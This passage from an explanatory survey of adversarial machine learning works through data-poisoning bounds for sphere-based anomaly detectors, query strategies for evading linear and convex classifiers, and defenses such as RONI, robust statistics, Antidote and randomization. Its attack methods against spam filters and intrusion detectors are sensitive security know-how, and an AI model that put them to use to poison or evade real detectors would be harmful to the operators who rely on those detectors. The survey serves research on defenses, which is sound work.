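With 1,000 clean points, moving the center one radius takes about 1,700 attack points, two radii about 6,400 and three radii about 19,100. The number of attack points rises exponentially with distance, which seems very good for the defender. A smaller sphere raises the number further, because the same distance then spans more radii, but it would also make the detector reject more harmless data.

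Barreno and colleagues presented the detector as an illustration, not a serious design. Their model has no clean data arriving during the attack, which favors the attacker. But the detector also never discards old data, and the exponential effort the attack requires depends on this.

### When old data expires

A detector that keeps every training point is slow to adapt to legitimate changes, so Kloft and Laskov studied a version that keeps only n points and discards one whenever it accepts another. They followed a general procedure from Laskov and Kloft (2009), *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning*, which Huang and colleagues later described as an extension of the Berkeley taxonomy. In this procedure, the analyst states how the learner and the attacker operate, specifies the attacker's constraints, works out the best possible attack and calculates a limit on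 what it can achieve.

In the simplest version, the detector discards weight equal to one average point. Each attack point then moves the center by 1/n of a radius, no matter how many came before it, so i attack points move it by

D = i / n

The table compares the number of points needed when the detector starts with 1,000 clean points and either keeps everything or always keeps 1,000.

| Distance in radii | Detector keeps everything | Detector keeps 1,000 points |
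|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | about 197 | 180 |
| 1 | about 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 3 | about 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 10 | about 22 million | 10,000 |

Discarding a random point gives the same result on average, and Kloft and Laskov reached an equally pessimistic conclusion about discarding the oldest point. They found that discarding the point most similar to the new one doesn't work either, although it seems safer because the rest of the data stays varied. In simulations the center still moved at a steady rate, and the rate increased with the number of features. With many features, this detector was even easier to move than the simplest version.

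They also tested the attack on real web traffic, using 2,950 harmless requests to a web server and attacks generated with Metasploit, a standard security testing tool. The detector, which discarded the most similar point, learned from 250 harmless requests. For each of 20 attacks, the attacker had to replace at most 35% of those 250 requests before the detector accepted the attack.

The attacks needed so little poisoning because they started close to the boundary. In a related test with 1,000 training requests, the typical attack of each kind was only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the sphere. The first row of the table shows that at such distances it hardly matters whether the detector forgets. The exponential bound is correct, but it would have given this detector almost no protection, because it only becomes steep at distances greater than the attacks had to cover.

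The attacker still has to turn the calculated points into web requests. Finding the request that best matches a given list of features is computationally hard in general. Kloft and Laskov approximated it by joining pieces of ordinary requests, which made the poisoned requests long and potentially conspicuous. They suggested putting these pieces in the body of a type of request that doesn't need a body, because the server should ignore them there.

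### When the attacker supplies only part of the traffic

So far the attacker has supplied every point the detector learns from after the attack begins. On a busy network, harmless traffic keeps arriving too. Kloft and Laskov model this by assuming that each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν and from ordinary users otherwise.

An attack point pushes the center forward by 1/n of a radius. The harmless points still average to the original center, so when the center has moved D radii, each of them pulls it back by D/n on average. The two effects cancel when ν = (1 − ν)D. On average the center therefore never moves further than

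D = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the center about 0.05 radii, and one who controls 20% can move it 0.25 radii. Moving it a full radius takes half the traffic. Sending poison for longer doesn't help, because the center stops once the two effects balance. This is a much stronger guarantee than the exponential bound, under which an attacker who keeps going long enough always succeeds.

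Written the other way round, the share an attacker needs in order to move the center D radii is

ν ≥ D / (1 + D)

This is Kearns and Li's formula with displacement in place of error. The two results are for different learners, but in both the attacker must supply enough bad data to balance the honest data that contradicts it. Both limit the attacker's share of the data, while the earlier sphere bounds limit the number of poisoned points. This difference matters again in research on poisoning language models.

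Kloft and Laskov calculated the share of traffic an attacker would need to supply for each of the 20 kinds of attack on the web server. It ranged from 5.5% to about 15%. For one of the hardest, an exploit against Microsoft's web server software, the formula gave 15.2%. In a simulation, this attack failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%, so the formula was very accurate in this case. Supplying 15% of the traffic to a popular website would take a large number of requests, but for a site with few visitors it could take only a modest number.

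The formula assumes that the detector accepts all harmless traffic throughout the attack. In practice, as the sphere moves, some harmless requests fall outside it. The detector stops learning from them, and the attacker's share of the accepted data goes up. Kloft and Laskov dealt with this by assuming that the detector stops retraining and returns to a safe state if its false positive rate exceeds a limit α. The center can then move at most

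D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

If the attacker supplies 5% of the traffic and the operator tolerates 0.5% false positives, the maximum rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii. However, the operator needs a reliable estimate of the false positive rate, and Kloft and Laskov proposed storing new data, for example for 24 hours, before letting the detector learn from it. Their model also assumes that the average of the harmless traffic stays the same. This assumption is harder to satisfy because harmless traffic changes, which was the reason for letting old data expire.

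### The cheapest input that passes

An exploratory attacker can't move the boundary and has to find a way past it. Lowd and Meek asked how many queries this takes. Their attacker has an ideal input, such as the spam message that would sell the most watches, but the classifier flags it. Every change to the message makes it less useful. Lowd and Meek measured the loss as

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᴬ|

Here xᴬ is the input the attacker would ideally send, x is the one actually sent, and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name from a spam message, for example, would cost more than removing most other words. The attacker knows one input that the classifier flags and one that it passes, and can query the classifier on any others. The goal is to find the cheapest input that passes, or one that costs only slightly more, using a number of queries that grows polynomially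 with the size of the problem. Roughly, this means that the number of queries doesn't grow exponentially as features are added.

For some classifiers, an attacker cannot reliably find the best input that gets through with a feasible number of queries. Lowd and Meek gave the example of a classifier that passes exactly two inputs. If the attacker already knows the one that is less useful to them, they can find the other only by a lucky guess or an exponentially long search.

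Linear classifiers are much easier to beat. They multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and flag the input if the total exceeds a threshold. Many spam filters work this way. When the features are continuous quantities, Lowd and Meek's method has four steps:

1. Start from the flagged input and change its features one at a time to match the input that passes. At some point the verdict changes, and the feature responsible must have a weight other than zero.
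2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the input lies almost exactly on the boundary.
3. Move the feature one unit away from the boundary. For every other feature, find how large a change brings the input back to the boundary. A small change means a large weight.
4. Return to the ideal input and change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, until the input passes.

Changing a single feature is enough because the classifier adds up the features' effects. If two features take equal effort to change but one has twice the weight, changing that one lowers the total twice as much, so the attacker has no reason to change the other. With more queries, the method can get as close to the minimum effort as the attacker likes.

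Many spam filters record only whether a word is present, which makes the weights harder to learn. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, meaning that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. However, an attacker can disguise a message without knowing which words matter. If every change counts equally, the attacker can start from a message that passes the filter and repeatedly undo one change or replace two changes with a single different one, as long as the message still passes. When neither step is possible, the message has at most twice as many changes as necessary.

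### Evasion without reconstructing the boundary

The method for continuous features reconstructs the entire boundary of a linear classifier, then uses it to choose the best input. For more complicated classifiers, reconstructing the boundary can take an exponential number of queries. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) showed that the attacker often doesn't need to reconstruct the boundary.

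They considered classifiers whose flagged inputs or passing inputs form a convex region. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a disk is convex but a ring is not. Linear classifiers meet this condition, and so does the sphere detector, because its passing region is convex.

Suppose an intruder can change two features of an attack, the size of its packets (x) and the delay between them (y). Both are zero at the values the intruder prefers, and the total change is |x| + |y|. The detector flags the attack whenever x + 2y is less than 12, but the intruder doesn't know this rule. They know only that the flagged region is convex, that every version with a total change of up to 1 is flagged, and that one version with a total change of 16 gets through.

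The versions that cost exactly 4 form a diamond around the preferred attack. At each of its four corners, only one feature changes, up or down by 4. If the detector flags all four corners, it must flag everything on or inside the diamond, because the flagged region is convex. In that case, four queries are enough to rule out every change that costs 4 or less.

If one corner passes, the intruder has an attack that needs a smaller change and can stop querying that diamond. They can also ignore any direction in which the detector flagged a corner of that size, since smaller changes there won't pass either. The size of each new diamond is the square root of the product of the current lower and upper limits.

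| Round | Cost tried | Answers | Lowest passing cost lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | All four corners flagged | 4 and 16 |
| 2 | 8 | Larger and smaller packets flagged, longer delay passes | 4 and 8 |
| 3 | 5.66 | Longer and shorter delay flagged | 5.66 and 8 |
| 4 | 6.73 | Longer delay passes | 5.66 and 6.73 |
| 5 | 6.17 | Longer delay passes | 5.66 and 6.17 |

After 11 queries, the intruder has an attack with a cost of 6.17 and knows that no other attack's cost can be more than about 9% lower. The true minimum is 6, achieved by increasing the delay by 6 units. The intruder never learns how much packet size would have to increase for the attack to get through, only that a change of 8 isn't enough. Lowd and Meek's method would have used queries to measure that feature's weight. The search would also have given the same answers if the boundary had been a curve that crossed the axes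 at the same points.

With d features, the diamond has 2d corners. For 54 features, the number in the Abilene detector, five rounds would take at most 540 queries. Nelson and colleagues also found a version of the search that needs fewer queries in the worst case, and proved that no method can guarantee success with fewer than d queries.

That calculation applies when the flagged region is convex. In the Abilene detector and the sphere detector, the passing region is convex instead. The diamond may then touch the passing region along an edge while the detector flags every corner, so checking the corners isn't enough. Nelson and colleagues adapted a randomized method for this case, but the number of queries grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of features. For 54 features that is about 460 million, before constants and logarithmic factors. The Abilene detector took one reading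 every five minutes, so this many queries would take more than 4,000 years. The number of queries is polynomial, so the problem still counts as efficiently solvable in theory, but an attack that long is impractical. Other methods may be much faster, so the figure doesn't prove that such a detector is safe.

The way the attacker measures cost matters too. The diamond comes from adding up the changes to separate features. If cost is ordinary straight-line distance and the flagged region is convex, Nelson and colleagues proved that any method needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. To guarantee a cost within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum, it needs at least

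((1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1))^((d−2)/2)

With 54 features, an attacker needs at least 6 × 10¹⁹ queries to get within 10% of the minimum, which is far too many to be practical. For an attacker who accepts up to twice the minimum, the formula gives a lower bound of only about 1,800 queries. The attack may need more than that, but the bound no longer rules it out as impractical.

### How far the query counts apply to real attackers

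Many attackers would settle for an input much worse than twice the minimum. A spammer who has found one version that reaches the inbox and still advertises the product has little reason to look for the best one. In the extreme case, under Lowd and Meek's definitions, an attacker for whom every passing input is equally good needs no queries, because they already have one that passes. A proof that the best input is hard to find therefore gives the defender limited reassurance. It is most useful when small changes would ruin the attack, because the attacker then has to stay close to the minimum.

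Other simplifications overstate the attacker's power. Lowd and Meek called it an idealization to assume that an attacker can query any combination of features, and Nelson and colleagues agreed that real queries have to be legitimate objects, such as e-mails. A real attacker may also know only some of the features or get unclear answers. A spammer can get fairly good answers from a public mail service by opening an account and sending it test messages, but an intruder may get no answer at all. Some defenses against probing limit this feedback.

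The search is also conspicuous because it starts from the attack the intruder wants to carry out and tries variations of it, so anyone who reads the queries can guess the goal. Nelson and colleagues set this problem aside because they were studying the best possible attack rather than designing a practical one. They also assumed the classifier stays the same throughout the search, and left open whether the method could work against one that keeps learning from the queries it receives.

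## Defenses against corrupted training data

In 2006 Barreno and colleagues followed their table of attacks with a table of possible defenses:

| Influence | Specificity | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causative | Targeted | Regularization, randomization | Regularization, randomization |
| Causative | Indiscriminate | Regularization | Regularization |
| Exploratory | Targeted | Information hiding, randomization | Information hiding |
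| Exploratory | Indiscriminate | Information hiding | Information hiding |

"Can Machine Learning Be Secure?" (2006) relies mainly on regularization to defend against attacks on training. It describes its discussion of defenses as speculative and leaves testing them to later research.

### Regularization

A learner normally picks the rule that best fits its training data. Regularization adds a penalty for complicated rules:

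f* = argmin over f in F of [ Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λJ(f) ]

J(f) measures how complicated the rule is, for example by adding up the squares of its parameters, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty can also favor rules close to what an expert already believes. Either way, the training data has less influence on the result, and so does anyone who has corrupted some of it.

SpamBayes already uses a mild form of regularization, because it mixes each word's raw score with a neutral 0.5 that has the weight of one training message. If this weight were 20 messages, ten attack messages would raise the score of a rare word, previously seen in two legitimate messages, from 0.45 to 0.62. At the normal weight, they raise it from 0.17 to 0.81. But SpamBayes ignores scores between 0.4 and 0.6, so at the heavier weight the filter would have ignored the word before the attack, despite having seen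 it in two legitimate messages. Barreno and colleagues recognized that depending less on the data makes a learner harder to mislead but slower to learn.

Stronger regularization can help an attacker. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, poisoned a linear spam classifier and varied the regularization strength λ by a factor of 100. When the defender also removed training points far from the average of their class, the classifier's error generally rose with λ. Their explanation is that a heavily regularized model can't fit both the poisoned points and the honest ones, so it makes more mistakes on honest data.

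### Reject On Negative Impact

The 2006 paper also suggested testing a newly trained intrusion detector on a set of known intrusions and variants of them. If the detector missed unusually many, someone might have corrupted its training data. This test can warn the operator, but it doesn't identify the bad data.

The Berkeley group's later defense, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each message separately. In the version that Barreno and colleagues described in 2010, the defender starts with an inbox of about 1,000 trusted messages and has to decide which new messages to add to the training data:

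1. Set aside 25 legitimate messages and 25 spams for calibration.
2. From the rest, draw three pairs of sets at random, each with 100 training messages and 100 quiz messages.
3. Train a filter on each training set, once with the new message and once without it. Compare how many legitimate messages and how many spams the two filters classify correctly on the quiz set, and average the changes over the three pairs.
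4. Do the same for every calibration message, to see how much an ordinary message changes the results.
5. Reject the new message if either of its average changes is more than three standard deviations below the median change for calibration messages.

In a small experiment in 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues found that dictionary attack messages, which contain a whole word list, harmed a spam filter clearly more than ordinary spam did. Each attack message made the filter recognize, on average, at least 6.8 fewer of 50 test messages as legitimate, while no ordinary spam message reduced that number by more than 4.4.

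The larger test in 2010 confirmed that RONI worked against dictionary attacks. RONI rejected every attack message, whichever word list the attacker used. The filter then recognized 95% of legitimate mail, compared with 47% after the Usenet attack without RONI and 97% with no attack.

RONI also rejected about 3% of ordinary mail. This caused the small loss in accuracy on legitimate messages, but the filter caught 87% of spam, up from 80%. Barreno and colleagues concluded that some ordinary messages harm the filter's training more than they help it.

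RONI did much worse against the focused attack, which aims to block one particular message. It removed only 7% of the attack messages when the attacker knew a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them. The table shows how often the filter still marked the target as legitimate.

| Target's words guessed | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
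| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0.0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 21% |

The quiz set contains only mail that has already arrived, so it doesn't include the future message that a focused attack targets. Training the filter on messages containing a rival firm's name and product names changes how it classifies the rival's bid, but few quiz messages contain those names, so the quiz results stay about the same. A dictionary attack worsens the classification of nearly all legitimate mail, including the quiz messages. RONI did somewhat better against focused attacks when the attacker knew more of the target's words, probably because more of those words also occurred in the quiz set.

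RONI has other weaknesses that would matter even against dictionary attacks. The experiments took about a hundred times as long as normal training, although Barreno and colleagues had not optimized the program and noted that the tests could run in parallel. RONI may also reject a new kind of spam that a user has labeled correctly, if it looks more like legitimate mail than like earlier spam. Because RONI tests messages one at a time, an attacker could split a dictionary among many messages to reduce the effect of each one, and some might then pass.

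RONI also needs an initial set of trusted data. As Koh and colleagues point out, a defender with plenty of trusted data could train on that alone. They considered it an open question whether a small trusted set is enough to stop attackers without also rejecting legitimate data that looks different.

In 2008, Gabriela Cretu and colleagues proposed another way to remove bad data, which they called data sanitization. It uses the time at which each training example arrived. They assumed that an attack would appear only in short stretches of a long training period. This assumption fails when an attacker poisons the data a little every week, as in the Boiling Frog attack.

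### Robust statistics

Robust statistics provides calculations that a small share of bad data can't change very much, so the defender doesn't have to identify the bad data. Suppose a detector has recorded traffic volumes of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. Both the mean and the median are 10. If an attacker changes the 12 to 1,000, the mean jumps to about 208 but the median is still 10. The median stays at 10 if the attacker also changes the 11 to 1,000, and becomes 1,000 only if the attacker changes a third value to 1,000.

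The breakdown point of a calculation is the share of the data an attacker must control to move the result as far as they like. It is 50% for the median and effectively zero for the mean, since a single extreme value can move the mean any distance, however large the data set.

The influence function measures the effect of a very small amount of bad data. Nelson defines it as

IF(z) = lim (as ε → 0) of [ H((1 − ε)F + εΔ_z) − H(F) ] / ε

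H is the calculation, such as taking the mean, and F is the distribution of the honest data. Δ_z puts all its weight on the value z, so the formula mixes in a share ε of bad data at z and measures how far the result moves per unit of ε. For the mean, this rate is z minus the honest mean, which grows without limit as z grows. For the median, the rate is normally bounded. If 1% of the data is bad and lies far above the rest, the median moves only to about the 50.5th percentile of the honest data, however large the bad values are.

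An attacker can still influence an estimator with a high breakdown point. An attacker who controls 20% of the data can push the median to the 62.5th percentile of the honest values, and one who controls 40% can push it to the 83rd. Robust methods also tend to use clean data less efficiently. When values follow a normal distribution, for example, the median needs about 57% more observations than the mean to be equally precise.

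The theory also gave some support to the 2006 proposal. Barreno and colleagues cited a 2004 study by Andreas Christmann and Ingo Steinwart, whose results suggest that regularization combined with certain loss functions limits the influence of any single training point. The 2006 table didn't mention that the choice of loss function matters.

### Antidote

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) applied robust statistics to the traffic detector for the Abilene network. The original detector used PCA, which measures how much traffic varies in each direction by its standard deviation. A few bursts of junk traffic, or chaff, can inflate the standard deviation.

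Antidote instead measures variation by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the readings from their median. Its breakdown point is 50%. In the example with five readings, changing the 12 to 1,000 raises the standard deviation from 1.6 to 443, but the median absolute deviation stays at 1.

There is generally no efficient way to find the best directions exactly under this measure, so Antidote uses an existing algorithm that compares candidate directions at a series of angles, keeps the best one and then searches more finely around it. The original alarm threshold was based on the assumption that the unexplained part of normal traffic follows a Gaussian distribution, but Nelson found that large values were too common for this to hold. Antidote instead sets the threshold by using medians to fit a distribution that allows for more large values.

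In tests with one week of poisoning, Antidote missed floods about half as often as the original detector did at the same level of chaff. The two detectors performed about equally well on clean data. Even with clean training data, however, the original detector was poor at detecting floods between Chicago and Los Angeles, a weakness that Antidote's method removed.

None of the chaff in these tests was designed to defeat Antidote, so an attacker who planned for it might do better. Chaff added at random times remained about as effective as the other kinds because it shifted roughly half of the readings by the same amount, which is close to the share at which the median fails. Even so, the damage in the tests was small.

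### Bagging and expert advice

A defender can also train several classifiers and combine their predictions. In bagging, each classifier trains on a different random sample of the training data, and the classifiers vote. Huang and colleagues discussed this in 2011 as a defense against evasion, but it could also limit the effect of poisoned data if the samples are small. Suppose 10 of 1,000 training messages are poisoned and each classifier trains on a random sample of 50 messages. About 60% of the classifiers will train on no poisoned messages and can outvote the rest. With 20 poisoned messages, only about 35% will avoid them, which is too few for a majority. Classifiers trained on 50 messages are also less accurate than classifiers trained on all 1,000. Ordinary bagging draws samples as large as the original data set, so almost every classifier would train on some poisoned messages.

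Prediction with expert advice allows for a much stronger attacker, who may control all the data. The "experts" are classifiers, which might use different features or training methods. For each new message, the defender collects their verdicts, combines them, learns the true label and gives more weight to the experts that have done well. Nelson measures the result by regret, which is the difference between the combined classifier's total loss and that of the best single expert:

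R* = max over m of Σₖ [ ℓ(ŷₖ, yₖ) − ℓ(ŷₖ,ₘ, yₖ) ]

Here ŷₖ is the combined verdict on message k, ŷₖ,ₘ is the verdict of expert m, and yₖ is the true label. Some methods guarantee that average regret per message falls toward zero as messages accumulate, even if an adversary chooses the messages and the experts' advice. A standard method follows one randomly chosen expert for each message, favoring those with better records. With M experts and K messages, it can keep expected regret below √(K ln M / 2). For 10 experts and 10,000 messages, this bound is about 107 mistakes.

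If the best expert makes 200 mistakes, the defender can expect to make at most about 307, even without knowing which expert will be best. An attacker has to fool all the experts, and if an attack succeeds, the defender can add a new expert designed to resist it.

The combined classifier can satisfy the bound and still perform badly. If an attack causes even the best expert to make 4,000 mistakes, a defender who makes 4,107 is still within the bound. The bound also offers little protection against a focused attack, since one blocked bid among 10,000 messages hardly changes the total number of mistakes. The defender also needs the true label of every message, including legitimate ones in the spam folder that the user may never look at.

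### Attacks designed to pass sanitization

Koh and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker plans for the defense. They trained linear classifiers on Enron e-mail and on film reviews, and tried five automatic ways of identifying suspicious training points:

- distance from the average of the point's class
- distance from that average along the line between the two classes
- how badly a model trained on all the data fits the point
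- how much of the point lies outside the main directions of variation, as in the Abilene detector
- distance to the point's fifth-nearest neighbor

Each defense discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class. None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried could get past these defenses, but their own attacks, which added 3% poisoned data, raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on the e-mail and from 12% to 29% on the reviews.

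Part of the method was to put many poisoned points in the same place. A defense that checks each point's neighbors can flag a single strange point, but it tends to miss a cluster of identical ones because each has close neighbors. Koh and colleagues proved that for common linear classifiers with two classes, an attacker can put all the poisoned points at two locations without weakening the attack.

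Defenses that compare points with a class average are harder to fool this way, since a few points hardly move the average. The attacker instead calculates which points would do the most damage while staying within the allowed distance. To get past the defense that removes badly fitting points, the attacker first chooses a model that makes many errors on test data but still fits most of the training data. They then search for poisoned points that would lead the learner to this model and that fit it well, so the points no longer stand out once the attack succeeds. One version of the attack took 27 seconds to find points that raised the error on the e-mail to 17%.

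The attacker in these experiments knew the honest training data, the test data and the learning method, and could choose the labels of the poisoned points. A spammer usually has much less information and control. Removing badly fitting points significantly reduced the damage when the defender used a different loss function or training procedure from the one the attacker expected. A person might also notice the poisoned points, which only had to pass automatic checks. The defenders had no trusted data, so the experiments did not test RONI. Still, the results make it hard to trust a sanitization defense that has been tested only against attacks designed without considering it.

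### Certified defenses

In 2017 the same three researchers had published a way to certify a defense by calculating an upper limit on the damage from any attack that gets past it. The method works because a model's loss on honest data can't exceed its loss on honest and poisoned data together. For many linear classifiers, the method can compute the largest total loss an attacker could cause using only points that pass the defense. If that loss is small, the model should also do well on new data that resembles the honest training data.

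The certificates covered the two defenses based on class averages. They showed that these defenses were sufficient for one set of handwritten digits and one set of animal pictures, but gave no useful guarantee for the Enron e-mail or the film reviews. Later attacks on the e-mail and the reviews showed that the defenses were weak on this data, so the lack of a guarantee was not just the result of a loose calculation.

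Koh and colleagues estimated that if a learner could directly minimize its number of errors, an attacker with a share ε of the data could add at most about ε/(1 − ε) to its error rate, at least on the training set. For 3% poison, that is about 3 percentage points, compared with the 21 points that their attack added on the e-mail data. Minimizing errors directly is computationally hard, so practical learners minimize a substitute loss that is easier to compute. This loss has no upper limit, so a few extreme points can have a large effect, as they do on a mean.

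Koh and colleagues doubted that better detection of unusual data would solve the problem. Even a defender with a perfect model of honest data can't always stop an attacker from choosing realistic points that badly distort the defender's averages. They saw more promise in learners with proven robustness, but the errors of many classical robust methods grow as the square root of the number of features, which is a factor of 100 for 10,000 features. Newer methods avoid this growth under certain assumptions about the honest data, and by 2018 Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues had a practical version for classifiers. Koh and colleagues called its first results promising and suggested that someone try to attack it.

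## Defenses against evasion and probing

An exploratory attacker doesn't alter the training data, so cleaning that data doesn't help. The defender can try to stop the attacker from learning how the classifier decides, or can build a classifier that is hard to evade even for an attacker who knows it well. The defenses in the 2006 table relied mostly on the first approach, listed as information hiding.

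### Secret data and features

In 2006 Barreno and colleagues doubted that keeping the training data secret would help much, because attackers usually know something about the problem already. Secrecy also limits how much data a system can learn from. An intrusion detector trained at one site is hard to copy, but it has few intrusions to learn from. A detector that uses the same rules at every site adapts to new intrusions sooner, but an attacker who obtains it can test an intrusion in private and expect the same result everywhere.

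They thought keeping the feature set secret might be realistic for systems with few deployments. But the classifier's answers can still reveal it. An attacker who knows the learning algorithm may need only a few well-chosen probes to infer what remains secret.

### Limited feedback, false feedback and decoys

Mail services can make probing harder by not returning undeliverable messages and by not loading remote images, since loading one can tell the sender that someone has opened the message. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues considered it impossible to block all such feedback, though blocking some of it makes the attacker work harder.

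The defender could also give the attacker false answers, much as an attacker poisons a learner's training data. The 2006 paper proposed a decoy in which the defender tricks the attacker into believing that the detector has never learned about a particular intrusion. If that intrusion then becomes more common, the defender knows that an attacker has been deceived.

Another suggested defense was to detect the probing itself. An attacker searching for the boundary submits many similar inputs close to it, so a separate program could watch for a sudden cluster there. Barreno and colleagues expected this to catch only naive attackers. They compared it to detecting port scans, in which intruders check a machine for open services. Scanners and detectors were already in an arms race there.

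They tested none of these ideas. They also didn't discuss how false answers affect honest users. A mail server that falsely reports a delivery misleads honest senders too.

### Randomized decisions

A targeted attack depends on how the classifier labels one or a few inputs, so a small random shift in the decision boundary may make it fail. The 2006 paper suggested randomization mainly for this reason. It cited work on digital watermarks, where random thresholds increase the number of probes an attacker needs to remove the mark. It also warned that randomization raises the classifier's ordinary error rate, and did not settle how much randomization to use.

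In the 2010 version of randomization, the classifier gives each input a probability of being flagged, then uses that probability to decide at random whether to flag it. Suppose it flags a certain spam message 60% of the time. A spammer would learn very little from one test message, but could usually estimate the rate to within about ten percentage points by sending 100 copies. On average, 40% of those copies would also get through. Barreno and colleagues recognized that attackers could still get the information with more work, and thought this kind of randomness was probably appropriate in "only a small number of scenarios".

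A defender can instead choose one classifier at random and keep the choice secret. *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2008) analyzed this defense with the game that Dalvi and colleagues had designed. In its example, the defender picks one of two classifiers with equal probability, and an attacker gains 5 points for getting an input past the one picked. The attacker loses 3 points for making a change that gets past the first classifier, or 6 points for one that gets past both.

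An attacker who knows that the first classifier is in use makes the 3-point change and gains a net 2 points. An attacker who doesn't know can expect to lose half a point with that change (0.5 × 5 − 3) and 1 point with the 6-point change that evades both classifiers (5 − 6). The best choice is then to leave the input as it is, so even the weaker classifier catches it. But if success were worth 7 points, the attacker would do best to make the 6-point change.

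Biggio and colleagues then tried the idea on SpamAssassin, which adds up the scores of hundreds of tests. They trained 100 sets of weights for these tests, each on a different random sample of 1,000 messages, and let the filter use any one of them. When spammers didn't alter their messages, the filter missed 0.97% of spam on average. It missed 19.55% when the spammer knew which weights were in use and 11.21% when the spammer knew only the 100 possible sets.

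Hiding the choice of weights prevented nearly half of the damage in a simulated attack. The spammer could lower any test's score by accepting a penalty, without having to write a real message that did so. This favored the spammer, but the game ended after one move, so the spammer couldn't probe. With ideal queries, seven yes-or-no answers would be enough to tell 100 sets of weights apart. More variety among the weights would make them harder to guess, but Biggio and colleagues warned that too much could leave the defender with a poor classifier.

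### Anagram's secret mask

Anagram, an intrusion detector that Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, in *Anagram*, presented in 2006, used a secret random choice in a different way. It examines the contents of network packets. During training it records every distinct sequence of n bytes, called an n-gram, that occurs in normal traffic. It then scores a new packet by the share of its n-grams that are not on record:

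score = new n-grams / all n-grams in the packet

The group's previous detector had only compared how often each byte value occurred, so other researchers had evaded it by padding a worm with bytes that made these frequencies look normal. Anagram also checks the order of the bytes, so such padding doesn't hide the worm's code. When Wang and colleagues padded the worm with ordinary web addresses from the target site, 15% to 20% of its n-grams still looked unfamiliar, and Anagram detected every version.

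An attacker with more room for padding could lower that share. Wang and colleagues therefore added a secret mask that divides each packet into two parts. Anagram scores the parts separately and uses the higher score. If 150 bytes of a 1,000-byte packet belong to an attack, the whole packet scores about 15%. If the mask splits the packet in half and 120 of those bytes fall in one half, that half scores about 24%. An attacker who doesn't know the mask can't tell where to put the padding.

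The mask has to keep at least ten neighboring bytes together, because shorter pieces would break up the n-grams. With this restriction, the average false alarm rate was about the same as without a mask, though it varied more from one mask to another. Wang and colleagues also considered an extreme case in which each packet carries a single harmful instruction and the rest is padding. To catch these packets, Anagram might have to flag 10% to 25% of all traffic. Wang and colleagues suggested sending the flagged packets to a closely monitored copy of the server for a second check, which makes false alarms less harmful but requires extra equipment.

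Anagram's designers assumed that attackers could not learn its mask without first breaking into the machine. *Randomized anagram revisited* (2014) showed that an attacker who can send chosen inputs to the detector for a short time can recover the mask, and that knowing it makes evasion easier than if Anagram had used no mask at all. The paper also described a simple countermeasure to this attack.

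### Features that are hard to fake

A defender can also choose features that an attacker can't easily change. The 2010 article gives the example of a spam filter by D. Sculley and colleagues that matches words inexactly. It uses sequences of characters, most of which stay the same when a spammer adds, removes or replaces a letter, so a misspelled word still resembles the original.

The training data can also lead a learner to choose bad features. Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan found that a well-known set of test data for intrusion detectors contained accidental differences between normal traffic and attacks. A detector could score well by learning these differences, but a real attacker could avoid them without weakening the attack. Barreno and colleagues therefore advised designers to make sure a detector relies on features of the intrusion itself.

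### Spreading the weight

Even good features are risky if the classifier depends on only a few of them. Suppose a linear filter adds up the weights of the suspicious words in a message and flags the message if the total is more than 4. A spam message contains ten suspicious words. The table compares two ways to weight them.

| | Uneven weights | Even weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Two words at 4, eight at 0.25 | Ten words at 1 |
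| Total | 10 | 10 |
| Total without the two heaviest words | 2 | 8 |
| Words the spammer must remove | 2 | 6 |

Equal weights triple the number of changes the spammer has to make. But if the two heavy words are much better evidence of spam, equal weights make the filter less accurate. A legitimate message containing five of the weaker words would score 1.25 with unequal weights and 5 with equal ones, so the filter with equal weights would block it.

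Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, built this kind of protection into training. Their learner assumes that an opponent will delete the K features of each example that most support the correct answer. The loss for one example is

loss = max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + s)

Here x lists the features, w lists their weights, and y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The term s is the sum of the K largest values of y·wⱼ·xⱼ, the support the opponent can remove. For the spam in the table, with K = 2, s is 8 under uneven weights and 2 under even weights. The learner minimizes the total loss plus a penalty for large weights, so it relies on a few features only when the gain in accuracy justifies the risk.

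This takes more computation than training an ordinary support vector machine, the standard method it builds on. With 1,000 messages and 1,000 words, the number of variables grows from about 2,000 to about a million. Globerson and Roweis considered problems of roughly this size feasible.

They trained both classifiers on only 50 messages at a time and deleted features from the test messages. On a public collection of mail, their classifier made fewer errors than the ordinary one, even when no features were deleted. On one author's mail, it did better until about 20 of the 185 words were deleted. Beyond that, neither classifier did better than one that labels every message legitimate.

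Globerson and Roweis tested their method under easier conditions than their theory assumes. In similar experiments with handwritten digits, they deleted pixels at random, whereas a real opponent would delete the most useful ones. They also chose K using a separate set of examples with the same number of deletions as the test set, so the defender in effect knew how much would be missing. The method also protects only against deletion, so it doesn't cover a spammer who adds innocent words, as John Graham-Cumming did.

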